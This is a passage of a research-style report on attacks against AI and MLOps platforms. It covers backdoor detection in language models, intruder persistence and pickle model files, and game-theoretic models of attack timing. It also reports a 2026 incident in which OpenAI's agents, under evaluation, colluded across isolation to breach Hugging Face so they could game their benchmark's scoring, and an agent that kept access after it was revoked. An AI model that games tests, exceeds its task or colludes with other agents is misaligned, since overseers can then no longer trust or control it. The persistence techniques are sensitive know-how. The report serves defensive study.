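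The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to the trigger. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model file, so the bank couldn't use it on the models it accesses through its providers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, which would make partial guesses less useful.

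Triggers based on a topic are also likely to be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have set it off. This tested the scanner's main assumption, not the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden behaviour to triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

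*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on about 800 backdoored models and found that none reliably exposed every backdoor. The best one tried about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. A defender who had to guess a phrase of several words would have a much harder time.

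Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they separated normal from backdoored behaviour almost perfectly, without knowing the trigger. They might not work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, since the backdoor is harmless until the agent acts on it.

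These methods are for language models and wouldn't suit the bank's fraud model, which returns a score instead of text. The bank could instead keep running a trusted older model alongside the new one and examine payments that the new model approves but the old one would block. A gang with a backdoor would profit mainly from these payments, because it wouldn't need the backdoor for payments the old model would also approve.

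Most disagreements between the old and new models would have innocent causes, since the new model has learned from newer data. If there were 500 a day and each took five minutes to check, the bank would need about five more investigators. The old model would also have to predate the gang's first change, and the bank may not know when that was.

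## Keeping access to the platform and choosing when to use it

A backdoor in the bank's fraud model keeps working without further access to the platform, but it does only what the gang designed it to do. A gang that can still log in can also plant a new backdoor after the bank removes the old one, copy each week's model, or read records that didn't exist when it first broke in. To keep that access, it needs a way in that survives restarts, updates and password changes. It also has to decide when to use the access, because each use may alert the bank.

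### How intruders stay

The most direct way to keep access is to add a login. Many servers keep a list of cryptographic keys that they accept in place of a password. An intruder who adds a key to the list can return even after the bank changes every password. An extra user account also works if nobody reviews the accounts. Help Net Security reports that in October 2026 LiteLLM found an unexpected account with an innocuous name in its own gateway, though LiteLLM later traced that month's attack to a different platform.

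Intruders can also launch a program through a startup script, which runs whenever a machine or application starts, or a scheduled job, which runs at set times. An attacker who plants the SageMaker notebook script that Hawkins describes gets in again every time the notebook starts. Hawkins advises companies to shut idle machines down on a schedule, which would cut the intruder's connection each evening. But the script would open a new connection the next morning, so companies also have to check what their notebooks run at startup.

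Malware can do the same without an intruder operating it directly. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026, for example, tried to install a service that would keep checking for more programs to run, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

Attackers can also hide malware in developers' own tools. In May 2026 attackers put malware called Mini Shai-Hulud into about 323 packages on npm, a public index of JavaScript software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the malware edited the settings of an AI coding assistant and a code editor so that its password-stealing program ran again whenever someone started the assistant or opened the project. It also copied these settings into other projects on the same machine. Replacing the assistant's model would not have removed the malware, because it was in the settings.

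An intruder who controls thousands of machines needs a way to stay in contact with them if defenders block the control server. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026) describes infected machines that worked out their control server's address from four words in a poem on GitHub. The attackers changed the poem 11 times, and each version pointed to a new server. Most of the victims seemed to run vulnerable versions of AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama. LiteLLM had released a likely fix in April, so some of the victims probably had not updated.

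An intruder with several ways in is harder to remove. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who started with Amazon credentials from a publicly accessible storage area. The intruder added new keys to four existing accounts and created a fifth account, called backdoor-admin. Including temporary sessions, the intruder used 19 identities and needed only one of them to keep access. If the victim had a 90% chance of finding each of the five accounts, it would find all five only 59% of the time. The intruder also uploaded a script that would start a notebook server open to the internet, which would have given access to the machine even after the victim cancelled every Amazon credential.

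Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy removes most of these footholds, but restarting it may not remove any. Many AI tools run in containers, which are easy to rebuild. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), which examines AI agents that carry out attacks for security testing, recommends a fresh container for each operation but notes that few systems enforce this. An intruder can survive the rebuild by changing the application's source code or settings, or by taking over the machine that manages the containers. The paper calls this "hard persistence", as opposed to "soft persistence", in which the intruder plants text in an agent's memory or saved skills. Planted text is less reliable because the agent may not act on it.

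### Model files that run code

A model file can also let an intruder back in. Many Python tools save models in a format called pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the model, which can include fetching and running a function. Loading the file therefore runs a small program. An attacker who can edit the file can add instructions to that program, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

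Hawkins swapped files this way on both SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning. The added command runs when the company deploys the model.

This foothold is in the registry, so if the bank wipes its scoring server and sets up a new one, the new server loads the same file and lets the intruder in again. The bank's weekly retraining does replace the file, so an intruder who wanted to stay longer would have to install something else before the next retraining.

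Newer formats such as Safetensors avoid the problem by storing only data, but pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face contained pickle models in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The two figures don't show how fast pickle is disappearing, because the later study left out older models, many of which people still download. Neither study covers companies' private registries, where an intruder would edit a file.

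A company that needs pickle can restrict what a file may do when it loads. By default, PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, now allows only functions on an approved list. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one model this setting would block. Some software libraries turn the protection off so their models will load.

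The alternative is to scan files before loading them. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25.1% of 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' tests. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every test file that referred to a dangerous function indirectly instead of by name. The researchers' own scanner follows a file's instructions without running the risky ones, then checks what the instructions are for. It caught all 92 malicious models in the test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, though attackers hadn't yet had a chance to design files to evade it.

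### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026 Microsoft described intrusions into three AI systems at unnamed organisations. The intruders kept their access in different ways, and one set up a continuing supply of stolen keys.

The first system was a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft is highly confident that the intruder got in through the gateway's exposed interface, probably by combining two known flaws to run commands without a login. The intruder read the gateway's settings in memory, including keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and its database login. The malware had three ways to send this information out, in case the network blocked one.

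The intruder then downloaded a program that looked like an ordinary system service, searched for other criminals' miners and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. The database login gave access to stored provider keys and to the "virtual keys" that the gateway issues to its own users. Changing only the gateway's master key would therefore have left some of the stolen keys usable.

To keep access, the intruder added a login key to a service account and set up scheduled jobs. Some of the programs restarted themselves, and the intruder marked their folders as unchangeable so that ordinary attempts to delete them would fail. The intruder also deleted rival miners' scheduled jobs.

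The second victim ran RAGFlow, which helps applications find documents and pass them to a language model. The intruder first made the server fetch a web address, which showed that the server would respond to outside instructions, and ran code on it several days later. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder got in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw the intruder used.

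The intruder hid a small program, or hook, among RAGFlow's files and changed the application to load it at every start. Whenever someone added or changed a model provider, the hook copied the new key, along with the provider and model names, and sent them to the intruder. If the copying failed, the hook suppressed the error and RAGFlow kept running. Microsoft saw no miner on this system.

Continued access through the hook can be worth more than one theft. Suppose the bank replaces its provider keys every 90 days, and a thief can spend $200 a day without being noticed. A thief who steals the current key at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average and gain $9,000. A hook planted at the same moment captures nothing until the bank enters its next key, 45 days later on average. But if the hook lasts a year, the thief then has about 320 days of use, worth $64,000.

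If the bank suspects a theft and enters new keys before it has cleaned RAGFlow, the hook sends those keys to the intruder as well, so the bank has to remove the hook first. Restarting the application would load the hook again, but rebuilding the container from a clean copy would probably remove it.

The third victim ran Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. Microsoft is highly confident that the intruder exploited a flaw to bypass the login. The intruder then created a workflow containing malicious commands, and Kestra ran it like any other. The intruder could now read the settings of other containers on the same machine, which often include passwords. The intruder also installed a miner. A later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's storage, which left fewer suspicious files behind.

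Microsoft's details don't fully support its statement that all three cases involved stolen credentials, lasting access and making money from the victim's computing power. Microsoft saw no mining on RAGFlow. On Kestra, the intruder set the miner to keep running after the session closed, but Microsoft describes no added login or startup script. The Kestra intrusion looks more like an attempt to earn money quickly, and the RAGFlow one more like an attempt to keep access.

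### Access compared with manipulation

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue groups both kinds of long-term gain under persistence. Its definition, as reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Persistence*, covers ways to keep access through restarts and changed credentials, and describes these as often involving poisoned data or manipulated models. Defenders have good reason to separate the two kinds because they need different repairs.

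| | Persistent access | Persistent manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder leaves behind | A login key, account, startup script, scheduled job or altered program | Altered training data, models, prompts or pipeline steps |
| What the intruder can do later | Give new commands, read new data and change plans | Benefit only from the change already made |
| Effect of replacing credentials | Ends access that depends on them, but not access through planted code | None |
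| Effect of rebuilding machines from clean copies | Usually ends it, unless the new machine loads an infected file | None, if the bank puts the altered data or model back |
| Effect of retraining | None, unless the foothold is in the old model file | Removes a swapped model, but repeats the effect of poisoned data |
| How the bank might notice | Unusual logins, programs or network connections | Unusual behaviour by the model, perhaps long after the break-in |

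An intruder may use both. The RAGFlow hook, for example, altered an application and sent out new information. Poisoned training data sends nothing out. If the bank finds and removes an intruder, it must replace all its passwords, but doing so doesn't show that its models are safe.

### When waiting pays

Suppose the gang has a login that lets it raise the fraud model's threshold for an afternoon, so that purchases with stolen cards go through. The gang may lose its access if it uses the login this week, but waiting is also risky because the bank may find the login anyway.

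In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a simple model of this choice. They had governments in mind, but the mathematics works for any secret capability. The attacker knows how much they would gain by using the capability today and how often gains of each size come up, but not when the next large one will come. The attacker therefore sets a threshold and uses the capability only when the gain, or "stakes", reaches it.

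The model has five inputs:

- S, or stealth, is the chance that the capability survives to the next period if the attacker uses it.
- P, or persistence, is the chance that it survives if the attacker waits.
- w is the value now of a dollar received one period later.
- p is the chance that the stakes in a given period reach the attacker's threshold.
- G is the average gain when they do.

If V is the value of holding the capability, then

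V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

With probability p, the attacker gains G and keeps the capability with probability S. Otherwise the attacker gains nothing yet and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

Suppose the gang has stolen cards worth $1,000 in most weeks, but one week in ten it gets a fresh batch worth $20,000. Let w be 0.98 and S be 0.5, so each use has an even chance of ending the access. If P is 0.95, the bank has a 1 in 20 chance of finding an unused login each week.

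If the gang waits for the large batches, p is 0.1 and G is $20,000, so the access is worth $2,000 / 0.1131, or about $17,700. If the gang uses the login every week, p is 1 and G is the average of all weeks, $2,900. The access is then worth $2,900 / 0.51, or about $5,700, which is about a third of its value when the gang waits.

Suppose that P is also 0.5, perhaps because the bank has begun to check its accounts closely. Waiting is then worth only $3,900, while using the login every week is still worth $5,700. The chance that a gang that waits will still have access when the first large batch comes is 69% if P is 0.95, but only 18% if P is 0.5. With these stakes, the two strategies are worth the same when P is about 0.68.

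Higher stealth favours frequent use. If P stays at 0.95 but S rises above about 0.91, the gang does better by using its login every week, because each use adds little to the risk of losing it. Under the general rule in Axelrod and Iliev's paper, attackers should wait when use is easy to notice, unused access lasts well and the largest gains are rare.

An attacker who gains the same amount in every period has no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who live off stolen card details, who should use a capability as soon as they can and for as long as they can. Cryptocurrency miners are in a similar position, but they can also choose how hard to use each machine. ShadowRay 2.0's operators, for example, limited their processor use. The model can't represent that choice because it treats S as fixed.

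### How long unused access lasts

For P, Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which other people independently found only about 3–5% of the flaws in two web browsers within three years. That suggests a P close to 1 for a secret software flaw. A stolen password is different because the bank may routinely replace it without knowing about the theft.

Still, many stolen keys last a long time. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said that some of the keys from the March 2026 LiteLLM theft still worked almost five months later, according to 24tv.ua's Ukrainian news report *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026). If every key had a weekly P of 0.5, only about one in two million would survive 21 weeks, compared with about a third at 0.95. Beaumont's statement doesn't give the share that survived, but P was probably well above 0.5 for at least some owners. A key that has already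 lasted five months is also likely to belong to an owner who rarely replaces keys, so its P is probably high.

The key used in LiteLLM's October compromise stayed valid for almost as long. By the dates in The Vanguard USA's account, the attacker first used it 136 days after it leaked. The attacker may have found it only in October, so the delay isn't evidence of deliberate waiting. The attacker published the malicious release 11 days after getting in, and by then LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule. Whether or not the attacker was waiting for such a change, they could take advantage of it only because they still had access.

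### When breaking in again pays

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker who loses access never regains it. In practice, the bank can shut an intruder out, and the intruder can break in again. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this contest as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one system. Either player can make a move to take control at any time, but neither knows who is in control until their next move. Each player's score is the share of time they control the system, minus a fixed amount for each move they make.

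The bank takes control by doing a full reset, with new credentials and rebuilt machines. Suppose it does this every 30 days, and an intruder breaks in again at a random moment between two resets. The next reset is then 15 days away on average. If control is worth $1,000 a day to the intruder, breaking in again earns $15,000 on average and is profitable only if it costs less than that.

An intruder who knows the schedule can do better by returning just after each reset. The intruder then keeps control for almost 30 days, so returning can be profitable even if it costs up to $30,000 each time. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn when a password changes by trying it now and then. To deter an intruder who spends $6,000 on each return, the bank would have to reset more often than every 12 days if the returns are random, or more often than every six days if the intruder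 knows the schedule.

Irregular resets can reduce an intruder's profit. Suppose the intruder must pay $10,000 to regain access after each reset. An intruder who knows that the bank resets every 30 days makes a profit of $20,000 per period, or about $667 a day. The bank could instead reset at unpredictable times that still average 30 days apart. If the intruder can find out about a reset only by paying to return, their best strategy under the formulas in van Dijk and colleagues' paper is to return about every 36 days, for a profit of about $305 a day. This protection largely disappears if the intruder can test a stolen password for free.

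The costs on each side matter even more. Suppose a day of control is worth $1,000 to both the bank and the intruder, a reset costs the bank $2,000 and a return costs the intruder $10,000. If both act at regular intervals without learning the other's timing, they reach a balance when the bank resets every 20 days and the intruder returns every 100, because neither gains by changing only its own interval. The intruder then has control 10% of the time and makes no profit. If the two costs are swapped, the intruder has control 90% of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets cheap, for example by running servers as virtual machines that staff can quickly rebuild from clean copies.

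AI may also be making it easier for attackers to return. In the intrusion that Brucato and Clark investigated, the intruder used stolen credentials to gain administrator privileges in eight minutes, probably with a language model's help. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can set up lasting access on their own. In one successful run, an agent using the model GLM-5.2 installed a test program on two machines that it couldn't reach directly. The program kept reporting back after the testers had revoked the agent's original access, stopped the program and restarted the tool that kept it running. That run had no active defences, so it is weak evidence of what an agent could do at a well-monitored bank.

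### Where the calculations break down

The gang doesn't know P or S, and has few chances to learn them because one failure may end its access. But it doesn't always need exact numbers. In the example with stolen cards, waiting is much better if P is 0.95 and slightly worse if P is 0.5. If those are the only two possibilities, the gang should wait when it thinks there is at least a 13% chance that P is 0.95. That threshold depends on the occasional $20,000 week, and a gang that overestimates its future gains will wait too long.

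Unknown probabilities also make the model hard to test against real cases. Axelrod and Iliev ask why the Chinese army would use its spying tools for everyday espionage instead of saving them for a crisis. They suggest that the army may have expected the tools to become useless soon (a low P) or to go unnoticed in use (a high S). Either would explain the behaviour, so the case can't confirm the model without separate evidence on both.

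Rival intruders make waiting less valuable. Suppose there is a 20% chance each week that another criminal removes the gang's access or alerts the bank. P then falls from 0.95 to 0.76 and S from 0.5 to 0.4. The value of waiting drops from $17,700 to $6,900, while that of weekly use drops only from $5,700 to $4,800. Rivals are common on exposed AI servers, as the deleted mining jobs on the LiteLLM gateway show. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a version of their game with three or more players but don't analyse it.

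Their basic game also assumes that every reset works. If the bank misses the intruder's foothold half the time, an intruder who returns at a random time keeps control for 45 days on average instead of 15, and can afford to spend $45,000 on that return. The bank can easily miss a foothold when an intruder has several accounts, a startup script and an infected model file. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, which is closer to a platform made of connected parts.

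Neither model includes what an intruder gains after losing access. Suppose the intruder in the bank's platform uses part of the 15 days to alter training data, and the altered data then brings in $200 a day for another 350 days. That adds $70,000 to the $15,000 from direct control, so the intruder could spend up to $85,000 on getting back in without losing money. Resetting every week instead of every month would shorten the intruder's control but wouldn't reduce the $70,000, as long as the intruder had time to make the change. The intruder therefore has a reason to alter the data on the first day, even if they plan to wait months before using the result.

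## What recorded attacks show about motives

An intruder who alters training data and plans to wait months before profiting from it leaves investigators little evidence. Most recorded attacks leave more, but investigators can often tell what an intruder did more easily than why.

### How investigators infer a motive

Investigators can rarely ask intruders why they attacked, so they usually infer motives from what was taken, ignored or sold, and occasionally from what the intruders said.

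Cryptocurrency-mining software is the clearest sign of a financial motive, because it has hardly any use except making money. Stolen credentials are much more ambiguous. If spies and thieves who resell model access are equally likely to copy the keys in a bank's AI gateway, the copied keys don't help the bank tell them apart. The intruder's next step is more informative. Testing which models the keys open would suggest resale, and searching for one customer's payments would suggest spying.

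Inferring an intruder's motive from what they ignored can be misleading. The attacker who put a cryptocurrency miner on a LiteLLM gateway in June 2026 may have wanted nothing else, or may have used an automated script that never checked what else the machine could do.

Different people may also want different things from the same theft. MITRE describes a group, Storm-2139, that collected exposed customer credentials for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and built tools to bypass its safeguards. Some members wrote the tools, others supplied them, possibly for money, and users made prohibited content with them, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

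Attackers' own statements also need checking, because an extortionist has reason to exaggerate a theft and a defendant has reason to deny the worst motive.

### Which evidence is strongest

Court findings are the best evidence of motive, because each side can challenge the other's account. Motive is still hard to prove in court, as when the judge threw out Linwei Ding's convictions for economic espionage but not those for stealing trade secrets. A lawsuit that hasn't led to a ruling is much weaker evidence because it gives only one side's account, such as ByteDance's claim that anger led an intern to sabotage its training runs.

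Victims who report an attack can often establish which systems the intruder reached, but they may not know who the intruder was, and they have a reason to play down the damage.

Telemetry, the activity records that security products collect, can show an intruder's actions in order, as in Microsoft's three intrusions. The analyst must still infer the reason for them, and sees only attacks on customers who use the product. Honeypots produce similar records, but the target is fake.

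Red-team exercises are the weakest evidence of motive because testers attack a system as part of their job. A successful exercise can be the best evidence that an attack works, but it doesn't show that any criminal wants to use it.

MITRE similarly calls an attack technique "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" only if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

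### What attackers did to Wiz's decoys

Wiz studied 90 days of attacks on decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama, ChromaDB and other AI tools. It found attackers stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency, often with methods adapted to the particular tool.

On LiteLLM, for example, attackers searched the running program's memory for the gateway's master key, because the key wasn't in a file. They also sent the gateway a question to find out which model was behind it. Wiz thinks the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the key, use the victim's allowance or move on.

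Other attackers tested whether AI agents could run commands for them by telling the agents to contact an outside server. When this worked, they installed a miner. On the Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. An administrator might well overlook such a folder on a server full of AI tools.

These attackers knew a lot about AI software, but they mostly used that knowledge for ordinary crimes. Wiz doesn't give the number of attacks, so its study is better evidence that these motives exist than of how common each one is.

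### Zenity's 10,000 attempts

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoy model servers, gateways and agents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, placed the decoys with several cloud providers around the world.

Attackers made almost 3,000 attempts to extract a LiteLLM gateway's master key and the provider keys it held. Nearly 600 more attempts, spread over six weeks, targeted a different LiteLLM flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The first came within five days of the flaw's disclosure.

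The number of attempts does not reliably show how many attackers there were. The key-stealing attempts came from just over 20 internet addresses, with up to 150 from each, and followed a consistent pattern, so one person with an automated tool could have made all of them.

Some attackers used the decoys' models directly. One group had run out of paid credits with its usual provider and was sending work from a team of AI agents through a decoy. Error logs showed that the group was using the decoy as a backup for when its other services failed. These attackers apparently wanted free computing, much as cryptocurrency miners do.

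In another case Zenity reported, someone used a decoy's model to run Strix, an AI agent for security testing, against a live French shopping website. The agent had instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, and repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was directing it. This case is better evidence that people use stolen model access against others than the hacking tool Sysdig saw on a hijacked Ollama server in June, which attacked only private targets. Zenity doesn't report whether the attack succeeded or what the person wanted from the shop.

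### What decoys can't show

Neither company reports an attempt to poison a model, but honeypots are a bad place to look for one. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* explains that a honeypot contains no sensitive data and that the researchers limit what a successful attack can reach.

A gang that wants to change a bank's fraud model gains nothing by changing a model on a decoy platform, because no bank uses it. The decoys would therefore probably produce much the same results whether such gangs made up none of the attackers on real platforms or a fifth of them.

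Decoys are open to the internet and deliberately vulnerable, so they mainly catch people who scan for easy targets. They are unlikely to catch an attacker who phishes a particular data scientist, or an employee who already has access to the real platform. An intruder who breaks in and waits six months for a good opportunity may do nothing revealing during a 90-day study.

Both companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, which is a reason to be careful about the cases they highlight, though not evidence that they invented them. Zenity gives a breakdown for only about 3,600 of the attempts it recorded, and the rest may include a lot of routine probing.

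### Counting MITRE's case studies

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue had 33 case studies by October 2025, and MITRE added 35 more between November 2025 and July 2026. Most of the new ones involve language models or AI agents. MITRE classes eight of the 35 as real incidents and the other 27 as exercises.

MITRE doesn't sort these cases by the four objectives, but its summaries allow a rough count of the 35 newer ones:

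| Main objective | Real incidents | Exercises |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confidentiality | 4 | 11 |
| Integrity | 2 | 6 |
| Availability | 1 | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | 0 |
| Control of a machine or agent, with no particular aim | 0 | 9 |

Several cases could fit in more than one row. Storm-2139, for instance, counts under cost because it used other people's paid accounts, but it also bypassed safeguards.

The last row shows a problem with using exercises to study motives. Researchers often stop once they have shown that they can run a command, whereas a criminal would go on to steal or destroy something, or to mine cryptocurrency. The lack of cost exercises is unsurprising, since nobody needs a demonstration that a stolen key can run up a bill.

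Theft is the most common objective in both columns, but the four incidents are quite different. One is the distillation of Claude, and two are malware campaigns that used AI services to help steal information. In the fourth, an attacker published a package that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. The first versions were harmless, but after the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released one that secretly sent them a copy of every email. This is a small example of waiting for a larger gain, though the attacker was waiting for more victims rather than holding access to one.

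The availability incident involved Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. In July 2025, someone used a GitHub token with too many permissions to add malicious code to the assistant's code editor extension. The code was meant to make the assistant delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension, but a programming error stopped the code from running. It isn't clear why the person wanted to cause this damage.

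Both integrity incidents were attempts at evasion. In one, a criminal group sold ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and videos to get past facial checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. In the other, the malware prototype's instructions failed to fool OpenAI's models.

None of the eight incidents involved poisoned training data or a replaced model, but MITRE's older case studies do include data poisoning. In one, someone uploaded altered ransomware samples to a shared platform, and several security companies began to classify the samples as ransomware even though most wouldn't run. The attacker did this without breaking into the companies' training systems.

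These counts don't measure how often attacks happen. MITRE's entry on Claude counts as one incident, though it covers three companies and about 16 million queries. The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, which affected thousands of organisations, isn't among the 35 cases. MITRE collects cases that help people understand attacks, so an unusual technique may be more likely to get an entry than another cryptomining attack.

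### The Hugging Face intrusion

AI agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The case is unusual because investigators could read what the agents had written about their reasons.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the break-in and was published on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. The agents got in through the pipeline that processes datasets, where they used a malicious dataset to run code on a server. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines over a weekend.

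The attackers gained access to a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. At this stage, it would have been reasonable to suspect that criminals were preparing an attack like the one on LiteLLM, since many companies download models from Hugging Face.

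Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had happened during a test of its own models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The security company Elastic writes that, by OpenAI's account, the models were trying to get secret information to cheat on the benchmark. It adds that, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, the agents accessed no customer content except challenge solutions in five datasets.

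The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the explanation that the agents wanted the answers. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later investigated and reached a different conclusion.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

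Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret piece of text as proof that it had broken into a program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate these texts without completing the tasks, so they had little need for an answer key. However, they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the text. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

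As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have submitted the texts and passed. An investigator who inferred the motive from what the agents stood to gain would have been misled, because the agents were wrong about what they needed.

A motive in this case means an aim the agents expressed in their reasoning, which may not fully explain their behaviour. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined partly because they thought it would help the group. METR found that they were generally inclined to help other agents.

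### How much METR could establish

METR's evidence about motive has serious limits, but it is better than most evidence about human attackers because the agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked, before anyone asked them to explain the attack.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could redact non-public information from the report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the incident.

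One online commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argues that the investigation can't count as independent because OpenAI had so much control over it. Others object to using a model to investigate an incident it took part in. These objections are good reasons for caution about details that only the AI analysis found, but they weaken the main conclusion about motive less, because METR supports it with quotations from the agents.

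OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* isn't a fully independent check, because METR and Redwood's assessment informed its analysis. OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.

The agents had two of the four objectives: they sought to breach confidentiality at Hugging Face so that they could compromise integrity at OpenAI by getting a false pass on the test. Their goal was tactical, even though the operation was large and lasted several days.

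### Whether states will target these platforms

CloudSEK's *AI Infrastructure as a Strategic Target in Modern Cyber Conflict* (2026) argues that MLOps platforms are the natural next target for government hackers. It appeared in March, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

CloudSEK reports that Iranian groups have kept access to networks for long periods before using it, and that North Korean groups have spread malicious software packages to reach developers. MLOps platforms would suit these tactics because their pipelines run continuously and hold cloud credentials. A state could copy an enemy's training data to learn what the enemy's surveillance models are trained to detect. It could also poison the data so that a model misses something important, or so that the enemy stops trusting the model.

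CloudSEK supports part of this argument with its own searches. Over three days, it found more than 100 exposed credentials for MLOps platforms and more than 80 platforms reachable over the internet. Some showed their full dashboard without a login, and others let anyone create an account. States could use these openings, but the findings don't show that any have. CloudSEK names several government groups but cites no attack by any of them on an MLOps platform.

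In the attributed cases, states used AI in other ways. MITRE's case studies include LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28. The malware used a language model to write commands for collecting files from infected computers in Ukraine's security and defence sector. The Russia-aligned and North Korea-aligned groups that ESET and SentinelLABS describe tried to stop AI tools from analysing their malware. None of these groups is known to have altered a victim's model.

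MITRE also describes an espionage case in which an unknown attacker kept access to a network for several months and used an OpenAI service as a hidden channel for commands. This supports CloudSEK's point about patience, but the attacker used AI to communicate and didn't target a training pipeline.

CloudSEK's forecast is plausible, particularly for military models, but CloudSEK goes too far in claiming that poisoned retraining data would leave no forensic trace. Altered records stay in the data store unless someone removes them, and good provenance records could show who changed them. If poisoning left no trace, a lack of known cases could never count as evidence against the forecast.

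### Insiders

The newer MITRE case studies don't identify any insider as the attacker, and decoys aren't designed to catch one. The best evidence on insiders comes from employers and courts. Ding seems to have wanted to build a competing business, while ByteDance alleges a grudge. Two cases are too few to show which motive is more common.

An employer may find it easier to establish an insider's motive because it knows the person's work history and can read their messages. But it may prefer to dismiss the person quietly, so public cases could overrepresent sabotage already discussed online and thefts serious enough to prosecute.

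### Why confirmed manipulation is so rare

Microsoft's three intrusions, the two decoy studies and MITRE's eight newer incidents include no confirmed case of someone breaking into an MLOps platform and secretly steering its model for months. Poisoning experiments show that such attacks can work, so technical difficulty alone doesn't explain the lack of confirmed cases.

One explanation is that attackers prefer quick money. A cryptocurrency miner starts earning as soon as it runs, and a stolen key is ready to use or sell. A backdoor in the bank's fraud model takes skill to plant and pays off only if the gang also has stolen cards. If so, investigators who catch intruders with access to models should usually find the models unchanged, and confirmed cases of tampering should remain rare even as companies get better at checking for it.

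The other explanation is that successful manipulation goes unseen. If so, companies that start checking their data and models should find tampering that is months or years old. Some should discover it by accident, for example when a bank investigates why it keeps missing one kind of fraud. Failed attempts should also turn up, because some people who try to poison a model will do it badly.

The known intrusions fit the quick-money explanation fairly well. The ShadowRay attackers could have reached companies' models but mostly mined cryptocurrency, and two of the three intruders in Microsoft's cases installed or prepared to install miners. Failed attempts at evasion are also easy to find. Many malware samples, for example, contain clumsy instructions for AI scanners. But there is no comparable collection of failed attempts to poison companies' training data.

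However, cryptominers are easier to detect than a few edited labels. Researchers can also collect malware from many victims and share it, whereas a bank's altered records stay inside the bank. The absence of failed attempts from the record is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

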